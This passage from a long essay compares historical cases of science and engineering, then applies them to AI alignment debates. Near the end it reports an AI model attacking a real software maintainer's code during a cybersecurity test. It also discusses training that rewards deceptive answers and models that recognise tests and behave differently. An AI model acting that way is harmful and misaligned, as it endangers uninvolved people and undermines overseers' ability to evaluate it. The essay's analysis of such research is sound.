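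Citations are also weak evidence of whether funding science is a good way to get technology, because they don't show what would have happened without the money. Azoulay, Li and Sampat, with Joshua Graff Zivin, addressed that problem in a 2019 study of the same agency. Its committees rank applications by scientific subject, but separate institutes fund them by disease, so some areas of research receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The economists used these differences in funding to compare otherwise similar areas, and estimated that an extra $10 million in grants led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

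This is much better evidence about funding than a count of events, but it works only where recent grants lead to papers that companies cite. It could not measure the value of Ohm's law, which Hindsight's engineers used routinely and had no reason to cite.

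## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A count of research events leaves out what builders tested and what they stood to lose from a mistake. The table compares the eight technical cases on these and other points.

| Case | What existed first | Theory the builders used | What they tested, and at what scale | Cost of failure | What passed back to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
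| Steam engine | Experiments on air pressure | Atmospheric pressure, later some facts about heat | Working engines, full size | Wasted coal, or a burst boiler | Thermodynamics |
| Britannia Bridge | A correct theory of beams | Beam formula with a measured constant | Small tubes, then a one-sixth model | Scrap iron for a model, lives for a bridge | Facts about how thin plates buckle |
| Lowell turbines | French turbines | Torricelli's theorem, conservation of energy | Full-sized wheels | Wasted water and a smaller fee | A formula for flow over weirs |
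| The Wrights' aeroplane | Gliders and tables of lift | Lift equation, their own propeller theory | Model wings, then full-sized gliders | A broken glider, or the pilot's life | Little at first, because they delayed publishing |
| Wing theory | Aeroplanes, and theorems about vortices | Frictionless fluid with circulation | Model wings in wind tunnels | A wrong prediction | Taylor's result on circulation in a viscous fluid |
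| Stanford propeller tests | Working propellers and two partial theories | Rules for scaling up from models | Three-foot models, then propellers in flight | A few per cent of efficiency | Little |
| Turbojet | Piston engines, propellers, superchargers | Physics of high-speed flight | Mostly whole engines, full size | A wrecked engine and lost years | Problems about flow between blades |
| Lasers, sapphire, nuclear weapons | Established physics, and a group that already had the skill | The same physics, with gaps | The actual device or crystal | Weeks of work, or a failed nuclear test | A better measurement of sapphire |

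In all eight cases, people knew something relevant about nature before the work began, but not enough to settle the design. The Wrights' propeller is the nearest exception, because they calculated its design and it worked well at once, but the calculation relied on their own wind-tunnel measurements.

The theory that builders used was usually old. Francis and Hodgkinson both relied on results more than a century old. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, since the first atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

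Builders used theory mostly to decide what to vary, or how to apply a model's results to the real machine, and they got the numbers from measurement. Cornish engineers managed without the theory because they could compare dozens of engines doing the same job.

Builders tended to use models when a full-sized failure could kill someone, and to experiment on working machines when failure would only waste coal or water. But lack of money could lead them to test at full size despite the danger. Whittle ran whole engines partly because he couldn't afford rigs to test the parts separately.

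Science often gained something, but sometimes only after a long delay. The management writer Peter Drucker counted seventy-five years between Watt's engine and the thermodynamics of Clausius and Kelvin. This is right if the count starts in 1776, when Watt's first commercial engines started work, but Carnot had found the limit on the efficiency of heat engines by 1824.

### Which came first?

In all eight cases, whether science came first depends on which step you look at. In the turbojet, the physics of flight suggested what kind of engine to look for, but the compressor came from existing superchargers, and engineers got combustion to work largely by trial. In the steam engine, knowledge of air pressure came before Newcomen's engine, but Cornish engineers used high pressure successfully before anyone could explain why it saved fuel.

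Nuclear weapons are the best example of theory coming before technology, because nobody would have arrived at a fission bomb by tinkering. Their designers still needed tests to learn when to trust their calculations.

Almost any history, divided into small enough steps, will seem to have science leading in some and technology in others. But which came first at a particular step can still matter. Newcomen's engine depended on the idea of a vacuum, whereas the Wrights could measure the lift they needed and lost little by not having the circulation theory.

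### The chain-linked model

The best-known replacement for the linear model is the work of Stephen Kline, an engineer at Stanford, and Nathan Rosenberg. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), put design at the centre of innovation instead of research. Their central chain runs from a possible market to an invention or a new arrangement of known parts, then through detailed design, testing and production to sale. Four other paths connect to it:

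- Problems in testing, production or use send people back to an earlier stage.
- People at every stage draw on existing knowledge, and turn to research if it isn't enough.
- New science occasionally makes a radically new product possible, such as the laser or the atomic bomb.
- New products, such as the microscope, give scientists better instruments.

The second of these paths has a definite order. Kline and Rosenberg's example is a carburettor that has to mix fuel and air down to the level of molecules. Its designer first considers whether she already knows of a device that does this, then asks colleagues, searches the literature and consults experts, and turns to research last because it is slow and expensive. The Wrights followed much the same order, and built a wind tunnel only after gliders designed from published figures fell short.

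Kline and Rosenberg also distinguish sciences that let an engineer calculate how a design will behave, such as mechanics, from those that don't yet. Without such a science, she has to make her best guess, build it, test it and redesign it, and the best starting point is usually an older design that worked. They called this "guided empiricism" and wrote that combustion chamber design still depended on it in 1985. The distinction fits the cases well. Hodgkinson, for example, could calculate the stress in a tube but had to measure when its plates would buckle.

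Their emphasis on gradual improvement also fits the history of steam power. An American power station needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. Better alloys allowed higher temperatures and pressures, the direction Carnot had recommended, and boilers and turbines also improved, so no single invention accounts for the change.

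Some of their examples are weaker. They say that nobody had an acceptable analysis of why a bicycle with a rider is stable, but the Cambridge student Francis Whipple had published equations for this in 1899. Their point about invention still holds, because people were riding bicycles long before then. They also say that work on wings forced Prandtl to invent methods that grew into a new branch of mathematics, but he presented the boundary layer in 1904, before he worked on wings. He came to it through a factory's suction system, so the mathematics still came from an engineering problem.

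The model fits Cornwall and Lowell best, because mine and mill owners paid for efficiency and engineers could quickly see how each design performed. It fits less well where there was no market. Kline and Rosenberg explicitly leave out military innovation, which excludes nuclear weapons and much of the turbojet's development. The sapphire experiments had no product to sell. The model is also hard to test, because its arrows allow influence in nearly every direction. Its riskiest claim is that research seldom starts an innovation, which Kline and Rosenberg support with examples but not with a count.

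### Pasteur's quadrant

The political scientist Donald Stokes objected to a different part of the post-war view, the idea that research lies on a line from basic to applied. His *Completing the Bush Model* points out that Louis Pasteur belongs at both ends of that line. Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level, but he studied them in spoiled wine and milk, diseased silkworms, sheep with anthrax and people with rabies. Stokes therefore asked two separate questions about any piece of research, whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether it is motivated by practical use.

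| | Not aimed at use | Aimed at use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's model of the atom | Pasteur's microbiology |
| **Does not seek it** | Not named | Thomas Edison's electric lighting |

Edison once noticed a current crossing the vacuum inside a lamp. He recorded it and went back to work on lighting, though pursuing it might have led him to the electron. Irving Langmuir of General Electric, by contrast, studied the physics of surfaces in electronic components, which were of a kind no scientist had seen until industry made them. His work won him a Nobel Prize and also led to valuable patents.

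Carnot belongs with Pasteur because he wanted both a general theory of heat and better engines. Prandtl belongs with Pasteur too. Boyden and Whittle fit reasonably well with Edison.

The scheme fits engineering science less well. Durand wasn't trying to explain anything fundamental about air, so his propeller tests fall into Edison's square. But he published general data that any designer could use, which is quite unlike a hurried search for one working product. The scheme only separates research that seeks fundamental understanding from research that doesn't, so it has no separate place for systematic knowledge of artefacts. Stokes also sorts research by its motives, which are hard to establish, as Project Hindsight's treatment of the transistor showed.

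*Pasteur's Quadrant*, the 1997 book in which Stokes developed the scheme, left the fourth square without a name. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a 2026 abstract for the American Physical Society, proposes naming it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In its example, people used existing nuclear physics to make something new, the atomic bomb, whereas Pasteur started from existing uses such as winemaking and arrived at new science. The contrast is helpful, but the bomb project doesn't fit the empty square by Stokes's own questions, because it plainly aimed at use. The abstract in effect classifies cases by the direction in which knowledge moved. On that basis, the turbojet resembles Fermi's case and thermodynamics resembles Pasteur's.

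Stokes described the longer history of scientific understanding and technical skill as two "loosely coupled trajectories". Each often advances without the other, but research like Pasteur's often connects them. The Cornish engines show how loose the coupling can be.

### Technoscience

Kline, Rosenberg and Stokes all treated science and technology as separate in order to describe how they influence each other. The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought the separation itself needed explaining. His *Science in Action* (1987) follows researchers while their results are still uncertain. One of his examples is Tom West, an engineer who secretly examined a rival company's computer. West judged its circuits, its cost and the rival's cautious management together, then decided his own team could compete.

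Latour argues that scientists and engineers succeed only with the help of many other people, including funders, officials, suppliers and users. When the work succeeds, a few specialists get most of the credit. He uses "science and technology" for what remains once everyone else is left out of the account, and "technoscience" for everything connected with the work before anyone has divided up the credit. His rule is that the observer should be as undecided as the participants about what the work consists of, so he doesn't replace scientific causes with social ones.

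This approach fits the wartime jet engine well, because shortages of nickel and labour shaped the German design as much as aerodynamics did. It also shows that Stephenson's team on the Britannia Bridge learned how thin plates buckle partly because the Admiralty had refused to let him build arches, which a history of beam theory would leave out.

Latour's concept of technoscience fits the dispute over wing theory less well. A historian who treats the Cambridge and Göttingen work only as technoscience overlooks the difference in standards that best explains the quarrel. Latour could reply that he lets participants draw their own boundaries, but then he must keep the distinction between science and engineering wherever they relied on it, as Rankine and Bairstow both did.

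Historians also use the word "technoscience" more loosely. *The Historiography of Science and Technology* describes it as a common label for an interactive model that replaced the linear one as historians watched science and technology change after the war. In that sense, the word suits nuclear weapons much better than Newcomen's engine. *The Case Against STEM*, an essay from the American think tank AEI, accepts that science and technology now overlap and strengthen each other but maintains that they remain distinct. It warns that people who lose sight of the difference may confine science to whatever looks useful. Bell Laboratories and Langmuir show that useful aims don't always narrow research in this way.

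### Can eight cases support a general answer?

Otto Mayr, then a curator at the Smithsonian, doubted that science and technology had a general relationship. He argued in 1976 that "science" and "technology" mean different things at different times, so historians should study how people in each period understood the two. At a 1973 workshop where he presented the idea, one listener asked why historians were so "hung up" on these meanings when political historians had stopped arguing about the meaning of politics.

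The terms for science and technology changed in meaning. Tympas, in *On the Hazardousness of the Concept 'Technology'*, notes that in the nineteenth century "technology" covered both applied science and the industrial arts. McCray describes research by the historian Paul Lucier on "pure science" in America. The term meant belonging to a select group with common goals for the astronomer Simon Newcomb, while for the physicist Henry Rowland in 1883 it meant work untouched by commercial and political corruption.

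But a change in vocabulary doesn't alter the order of events. A historian can ask whether Hodgkinson had a formula, where he got it and what he still had to measure, without deciding whether he was a scientist. Mayr's objection applies more to the last column of the table, because filling it in requires deciding whether a formula for weirs counts as science. *Building on What We Have Learned* (Shapere 1998) accepts that science, technology and their relations all change over time, but argues that the changes can be understood. According to Mokyr, the common account that science and technology have steadily drawn closer since 1850 is only partly correct, because untrained inventors who relied on luck and energy remained important in the twentieth century.

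The historian Sungook Hong warned in 1999 that conclusions drawn from a few case studies are often misleading. He preferred to look at the long run, in which instruments, new laboratories and people who worked in both science and technology gradually made the boundary between them easier to cross. Boyden's hook gauge was one such instrument, Prandtl's institute at Göttingen one such laboratory, and Rankine one such person.

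Hong's warning is sound. Even if historians had picked these eight technologies at random and found the same pattern in all of them, the pattern could still be absent from almost a third of all technologies, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In fact, historians often chose them to illustrate an idea, and Collins admitted that the laser suited his argument unusually well.

A few cases can still refute a claim about all technology. The Cornish engines show that engineers can make large improvements without a correct theory of why they work. Cases can also show how knowledge helps, which a count can't. *The Relationship Between Science and Technology*, a *Research Policy* article, lists at least six ways in which science contributes to technology, including direct ideas for new devices, tools for design, and laboratory instruments that are later used in industry. Someone planning research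 can ask which of these a project needs, even without knowing how common each is.

The choice of cases affects what they seem to show. Four of the eight come from aviation, where engineers could test small models cheaply and had good rules for scaling up the results. These four also share people, equations and wind tunnels, so they are not really independent. Kline and Rosenberg's examples of combustion and drugs suggest that testing can be far slower and less certain in other fields.

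These cases probably understate the influence of science, because many come from historians such as Layton and Vincenti, who were looking for knowledge that engineers had produced themselves. A set that included radio, synthetic dyes and the transistor would look more science-led. Gardner (1995), in *The Relationship between Technology and Science*, describes the opposite bias, arguing that the applied-science view led historians to exaggerate the importance of scientific ideas.

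Most of the cases are also British or American, and nearly all concern the invention or improvement of new machines. Edgerton, in *Crucial but humble advances are ignored by academic research*, complains that standard histories focus far too much on invention. He cites as a counterexample the German army of the Second World War, which depended more on horses than Napoleon's had.

The most serious bias in the choice of cases is towards success. Kline and Rosenberg note that the great majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market, but few such failures appear here. This makes it hard to tell which methods helped, because people who failed may have used the same ones, as Langley's years of experiments suggest.

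## How AI researchers use this history

AI researchers often cite the steam engine and the aeroplane when they argue about how to do their own work. Most of them give the history only a sentence or two, and they use the same machines to support opposite conclusions.

### Machine learning as alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become "alchemy", because it relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. *Google AI Expert*, a Live Science report, quotes him pointing out that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought AI had become too important to society to rely on such methods.

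Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineering artefacts had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He thought this happened because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it matters in practice. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later developed the theory behind it. He also thought that demanding theory was dangerous. He believed the field had neglected neural networks for over ten years because researchers preferred provable methods, and nobody could prove that training a neural network would settle on a good solution.

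In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" about a system's small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by intuition. He said he was not asking for more mathematics. He and several colleagues later proposed that researchers delete parts of an algorithm one at a time and check whether the rest still works.

LeCun's history is not an argument against Rahimi's request, which was roughly for simple, careful experiments. Watt had no thermodynamics, but he and the Wrights relied on experiments of that kind.

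His comparison is only partly right. Historians of alchemy, including Lawrence Principe and William Newman, have shown that many alchemists weighed their materials carefully and worked from theories about what metals are made of. They hoped to make gold because those theories were wrong.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a response to the exchange, compares alchemy to cryptography before its modern theory. This comparison is a more useful warning because a cipher can seem to work while an enemy reads the messages, whereas an engine that pumps water plainly works. Many people thought the Vigenère cipher was unbreakable for centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack in 1863.

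### LeCun's five examples

| LeCun's claim | What came first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The telescope preceded optics | Dutch spectacle-makers had telescopes by 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained them in 1611. Scholars had studied refraction since antiquity. | Half right |
| The steam engine preceded thermodynamics | Newcomen's engine dates from 1712 and Carnot's essay from 1824. The science of air pressure preceded both. | Right |
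| The aeroplane preceded aerodynamics | The Wrights flew without a theory of lift, but they had tables of measured lift and their own theory of propellers. | Half right |
| Radio preceded information theory | Guglielmo Marconi sent radio signals in the 1890s, and Claude Shannon published his theory in 1948. James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s. | Right |
| The computer preceded computer science | University departments came after the machines, but Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built one. | Half right |

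LeCun pairs each machine with a later theory, but an opponent could pair most of them with an earlier one, such as radio with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. LeCun's explanation of the pattern fits Carnot, who studied heat because engines mattered, but not Maxwell, who worked before there was a radio industry. LeCun also chose his five examples, so they can't show what "almost always" happens.

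### Did engine builders need the mathematics of heat?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading advocate of theory first, used the steam engine in a debate with Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. They were debating whether an AI could invent nanotechnology by combining many shallow thoughts. Ngo offered the car as a comparison. He said that it has thousands of parts and that some deep principles govern its engine, but that people didn't need those principles to build early versions.

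Yudkowsky answered that this was "not historically true at all". He said that getting steam engines to work had depended on understanding quantities of heat and how heat flows, and that "it didn't happen until the math was there". He expected nanotechnology to need new abstract concepts too. He thought an AI able to invent them would probably think deeply enough to notice its human makers, and so be dangerous.

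Yudkowsky was wrong about the steam engine. Newcomen's engines drained mines for about fifty years before Joseph Black discovered latent heat, and Cornish engineers later multiplied the efficiency of Watt's design without a sound theory. Palmer even drew wrong conclusions about the Cornish engines from the mathematics of heat.

Watt and Smeaton needed careful measurement and arithmetic, and a mechanic who only tinkered would probably not have matched them. Some readers have made a stronger claim to defend Yudkowsky, crediting Watt's condenser to Black, but Watt denied this and was probably right.

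Ngo's example was the car, though, and its engine came after thermodynamics. Nikolaus Otto built his four-stroke engine in 1876 with a mistaken idea of why it ran smoothly. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's limit on efficiency and looked for an engine that would come closer to it. He had to abandon his original plan for burning the fuel, but he knew from theory that a much more efficient engine was possible. So Ngo was right about the first car engines. Yudkowsky's view fits one important successor, Diesel's engine, and the atomic bomb would have supported it better than the steam engine.

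### Soares and Angelou on theory

Nate Soares (2023), also of MIRI, writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI "used to be a science". He means that early researchers tried to understand thought, whereas their successors train enormous networks without understanding them. He argues that humanity will have to rely on a theory of cognition the first time an AI can really seize power, because no rehearsal can reproduce that situation. He adds that most theories fail when people first use them under new conditions. For example, Newton's mechanics predicted the motion of the planets very well but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

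Soares is right about Newton, and the history of engineering includes similar failures. For example, the theory of supersonic wings that Vincenti tested gave the wrong drag because it left out friction. Soares would rather humanity stopped and found another route, with a real science of AI as the fallback, and he does not conclude that theorists will succeed.

One commenter compared Soares's opening to saying that "aerodynamics used to be a science until people started building planes". The objection is fair because aerodynamics advanced quickly once there were aeroplanes to explain. His defenders replied that aeronautical engineers could predict much more about their machines than AI researchers can about theirs.

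Some people treat the Wright brothers as a model for alignment because they worked on steering before they added an engine. One commenter called this revisionist and said that the brothers first improved their gliders' performance, which let them solve control quickly. Both accounts are partly right, since the brothers did put control first but finished the steering system only after using wind-tunnel tests to design better wings.

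Eleni Angelou, a philosopher of science, suggests more broadly in *There is no royal road to alignment* that theory has come first in most of the history of science, and that where it hasn't, "we don't have science, we have engineering". The first part is wrong as a generalisation. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, discovered X-rays in 1895 when a screen unexpectedly glowed, and no theory had led him to look for them. The second part makes the claim true by definition, because it counts every counterexample as engineering. Angelou presents all this as tentative. Her practical conclusion is close to that of the engineering-first camp, since she thinks no shortcut would spare alignment researchers empirical work.

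### Does theory need evidence first?

The engineering-first camp also argues from history that reasoning without new evidence goes wrong because small errors build up. If each step of an argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a fifty-step argument has only about an 8 per cent chance of being right at every step. In the camp's view, experiments catch such errors early, and a field without them splits into rival schools that never settle anything, as happened in astronomy before the telescope and in medicine until the twentieth century.

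The example from astronomy is wrong. Kepler used Tycho Brahe's naked-eye observations to find that planets move in ellipses. His work still supports the underlying point, because he needed decades of Brahe's data.

The dates in the same argument are right. More than fifty years passed between Watt's condenser and Carnot, and more than 150 between Newcomen and a mature thermodynamics. Its claim that Henry Bessemer developed his steel process by purely empirical means is half right, because the first firms to license the process got brittle metal, and chemical analysis traced the trouble to phosphorus in their ore. Its claim that theory entirely guided radio is too strong. In 1901 Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic, although physicists expected the waves to travel in straight lines and miss the receiver. Its concession that nuclear weapons came from theory physicists mostly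 already had is right.

Not everyone who accepts this history finds it reassuring, because a fifty-year gap between building a superintelligent AI and understanding it could be fatal. Some researchers therefore propose deliberately creating the failures they fear, for example by training small, weak models to deceive and then studying how they do it.

Other researchers doubt that the usual methods of science or engineering can be applied to alignment unchanged. They compare alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, for which nobody can collect samples or try a drug. They suggest borrowing from theoretical computer science, which can show that a whole class of problems is hard without trying every case. One of their examples is smoothed analysis, which explains why the simplex method, a standard procedure for planning and scheduling, is fast in practice although some rare inputs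 make it extremely slow. In the history of the simplex method, however, practice came before theory. George Dantzig devised the method in 1947, and people had used it for over fifty years before Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained its speed.

The comparison with an unseen disease is partly right. Nobody can test an AI that doesn't exist, but engineers have sometimes worked on failures before they happened, as Schelp did with propellers. Experiments had already begun to show the propeller problem, though, and alignment researchers may not have that advantage.

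Another proposal models alignment research on the history of the steam engine. People built engines, discovered that temperature and entropy were the quantities to track, related them to pressure, and arrived at thermodynamics. Finally, they explained thermodynamics with statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of molecules behave. Alignment researchers would similarly study existing networks, find the quantities that matter, and work towards theorems about when a model will not deceive.

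The beginning and end of this sequence are right, but the middle is out of order. Scientists had thermometers and knew how the pressure of a gas varies with its volume before Newcomen built his engine. Rudolf Clausius named entropy only in 1865, after he and Thomson had set out the laws of thermodynamics, so no early engineer could have tracked it. Cornish engineers tracked duty, which let them compare engines but didn't explain why one was better. So a measurement that helps people improve a system may not be the one they need to develop a theory of it.

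### Is agent foundations mathematics or science?

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that his field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its researchers study something real, powerful agents, but almost entirely by proving theorems. He can't experiment on such agents because they don't exist, and building one would be too dangerous. He doesn't think he lacks data, since researchers already know how computation and learning algorithms work, but he says they have not yet understood what follows from that.

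His main precedent is the theory of computation. He is right that Turing worked it out without experiments, and that much of the theory of quantum computing came before quantum computers. But he is wrong that Turing's aim in 1936 was to help people build better computers. Turing was answering a question in logic, whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable, and the "computers" he described were people calculating on paper.

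Altair also says that people invented fully general programming languages before fully general computers, which is half right. Konrad Zuse had designed an advanced language by 1945, but nobody ran it for decades, and the languages that programmers used came after the computers.

He adds that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". This is also half right. The first reactor worked in 1942 and the first bomb in 1945, but Enrico Fermi's group had measured about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the reactor, and the bomb's designers had tested its explosive parts many times. Later designs did not always work as expected. In 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford shut down within days of starting, because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. It recovered because its builders had left room for extra fuel. In 1954 an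 American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium.

An anonymous commenter objected that Altair had chosen successful examples, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter added that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and asked why a theory of agents shouldn't apply to humans or existing AI models, which researchers can test now. Another commenter answered by listing concepts that came from thought alone, including Turing machines, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are a kind of irregular crystal. Altair said he would check his theory against reality once he had one.

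The list is partly right. Schrödinger made his prediction by reasoning, but he drew on experiments in which X-rays caused mutations. Shannon developed information theory at a telephone company. People arrived at these concepts by thinking, but most of them already had a body of evidence or a working technology to think about.

Altair and a colleague, Elizabeth, have also discussed studying how chaos theory became an established field, since it too lies between mathematics and science. That precedent may not support working without experiments. Henri Poincaré found chaotic motion mathematically around 1890, but the subject became widely studied only after Edward Lorenz came across it in a computer simulation of weather in the early 1960s.

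### The 2026 arguments

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a theory of how neural networks learn is emerging and will resemble physics. This theory, which they call "learning mechanics", would predict overall quantities, such as how performance improves with size, rather than the value of every connection. They hope it will also give AI safety research a firmer basis, because governments can't easily regulate something nobody can describe.

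The paper offers two precedents. The first, that steam engines helped motivate thermodynamics, is right. The second is that people developed aeroplanes through "trial and error" and inspiration from nature, which helped motivate aerodynamics. "Trial and error" is a poor description of the Wrights' work, because they measured wings systematically and used calculations to design their propellers. The claim that aeroplanes helped motivate aerodynamics is partly right. Aviation brought money and problems to Prandtl's group, but he had discovered the boundary layer before he worked on wings. The paper is right that the resulting theory improved aircraft.

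Its evidence from AI looks more like Durand's propeller tests than Carnot's theorem. For example, theory already helps engineers choose training settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one. Researchers also have an advantage over engine builders because they can record every quantity inside a network as it learns.

Other defenders of theory answer the complaint that intelligence is too messy for simple laws by pointing out that motion and life also looked too messy before Newton and Darwin. But Newton had Kepler's laws to work from, and Darwin had spent years collecting specimens and questioning animal breeders.

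In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) draws on the history of alignment research itself. Around 2016, Paul Christiano argued that engineers might build artificial general intelligence without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that alignment researchers should prepare for this. Ngo thinks the prediction has held up well, but he criticises the work that followed. He argues that researchers, partly in the name of safety, trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which helped make ChatGPT possible and speed up the whole industry. Christiano disputes how much this training mattered to ChatGPT's success.

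Ngo now supports agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people build without understanding them. He thinks Christiano overlooked this option because Christiano, like MIRI, saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build a different kind of AI from scratch.

History supports Ngo on one point. People have often built machines without needing a theory and explained them later. Those explanations have only sometimes helped with the same machines. Prandtl's formula for induced drag soon helped designers choose the span of a wing, but thermodynamics did not restart the improvement of Cornish pumping engines after it had stalled.

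## Whether "theory first or engineering first" is the right question for alignment

Carnot's limit, Hodgkinson's figures for iron tubes and the argument against fast propellers could all be called "theory", but engineers needed them at different times. Cornish engines improved without Carnot's limit, whereas the argument against fast propellers was useful only because it came before the propellers failed. So anyone who asks whether theory should come first in alignment has to say which kind of theory they mean.

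### Four kinds of theory

Fundamental science explains why things happen, and in alignment it might explain why a network learned one behaviour when it could have learned several. For example, a model might get equally high marks in training by helping people or by appearing to help them, and nobody can yet calculate which it will learn. Simon and colleagues describe a much simpler case in which theorists can make this kind of calculation. If they remove the non-linear steps from a network, they can often solve the equations of its training, and they find that it learns the strongest patterns in its data first.

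One example of engineering science comes from training models on people's ratings. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to score well on it. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far this score can rise before the main model's answers get worse.

Calculating tools give a number that someone can use to make a decision. If a model passes 300 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a model that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). A developer can use this rule without knowing how the model works.

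There are also arguments that a working method will fail. For example, training on people's ratings works while people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it may start to reward deception once models can write wrong answers that look right. This possible failure resembles a presumptive anomaly.

*How theory can help AI safety*, an essay in defence of agent foundations, suggests that the field could help by producing qualitative results rather than numbers that programmers can use directly. For example, it could show that some outcome becomes exponentially less likely under certain conditions. The field could also prove that something is possible. A mathematical description of a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it, would give engineers a reason to try to build one.

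### Do small tests predict large systems?

Durand could test a three-foot propeller and calculate the thrust of an eight-foot one. AI developers have similar rules for training. A network's loss measures how badly it predicts data it has not seen. It falls with the amount of computation used in training, C, roughly as

L = kC^(−b)

Early studies of language models found that b was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers fit k and b to small networks and extend the curve to a large one. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can reliably predict b for realistic networks, so it has to be measured, as Hodgkinson's f was. The law also holds only within a family of designs, just as Durand's curves did.

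Developers can carry over training settings too. The learning rate, η, determines how much a network changes at each step of training, and the best value normally falls as the network gets wider. Theorists found a way to write it as

η = η₀ × width^c

Theory supplies the exponent c, and tests on a small network supply the coefficient η₀. With one common training method, c is −1 for most of the network's connections, so a network 16 times as wide needs a sixteenth of the learning rate for those connections. Francis's formula for flow over a weir also combined an exponent from theory with a coefficient from trials. The theory of learning rates strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain why the method works so well on real ones.

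This is parameter variation with rules for scaling up. It predicts performance well, but not whether a model will do what its users intend. Simon and colleagues compare the study of training settings to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. Nobody has found such a number for alignment, so nobody knows which features of a test have to match real use.

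### Can the goal be measured?

People's intentions are harder to measure than a turbine's power. Engineers turned pilots' opinions into measurable targets, but pilots could feel whether an aeroplane handled well, whereas people who rate a model's answers often can't tell whether a long program is correct.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment shows what can happen when the measure is slightly wrong. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller ones to imitate it. A language model then wrote several answers to each question, and they kept the one that a small reward model liked best. If d measures how far this selection moves the answers from where they started, the large reward model's score changed by about

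d(α − βd)

The answers improve until d reaches α/(2β), then get worse, and at α/β they are no better than at the start. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so a developer could estimate them for a bigger one. But the experiment had a well-defined "true" score only because a model supplied it.

Asking a model about its behaviour is also an unreliable way to measure it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test on Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. During the test, the model tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. As they added evidence that the maintainer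 was real, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. An explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped it.

### Making a predicted failure quantitative

The case against fast propellers had a measurable quantity, a known limit and a geometric reason why no design could escape it.

The argument that today's training will fail on more capable models has few of these. To see what would support it, suppose that training favours whichever kind of answer graders approve more often. I invented the figures below, assuming that each generation of models takes on harder tasks, so graders approve fewer right answers, and that each generation also writes more convincing wrong ones.

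| Generations from now | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong answers approved, with better checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45% | 15% |
| 1 | 85% | 55% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 4 | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| 5 | 65% | 95% | 65% |

After the third generation, training rewards convincing wrong answers more than right ones. Better checking delays this by two generations. If checking kept improving as fast as the models did, the failure might never happen, just as optical lithography kept improving past its supposed limits.

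Researchers could measure these percentages on successive models, using questions whose answers they already know. They would then need a reason to trust the extrapolation. To match the propeller case, they would also need to show that no practical improvement in checking could keep up.

*How theory can help AI safety* uses chaos theory as an example of how strong such an argument can be. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an error of 1 per cent grows to 100 per cent in about 13 days. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately delays this by only about a week. The essay admits that alignment has nothing comparable for one of its central questions, which is what happens in the long run if an AI pursues goals that differ slightly from people's. Many researchers' views about the danger depend on the answer.

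### A wing does not know it is in a wind tunnel

Wind tunnels can mislead engineers too. The walls disturb the flow, and near the speed of sound, shock waves made many measurements useless until engineers built tunnels with slotted walls in the late 1940s. But these errors came from the tunnel, and engineers could study and correct them. The most serious difference between alignment and the historical cases is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a wing can't do.

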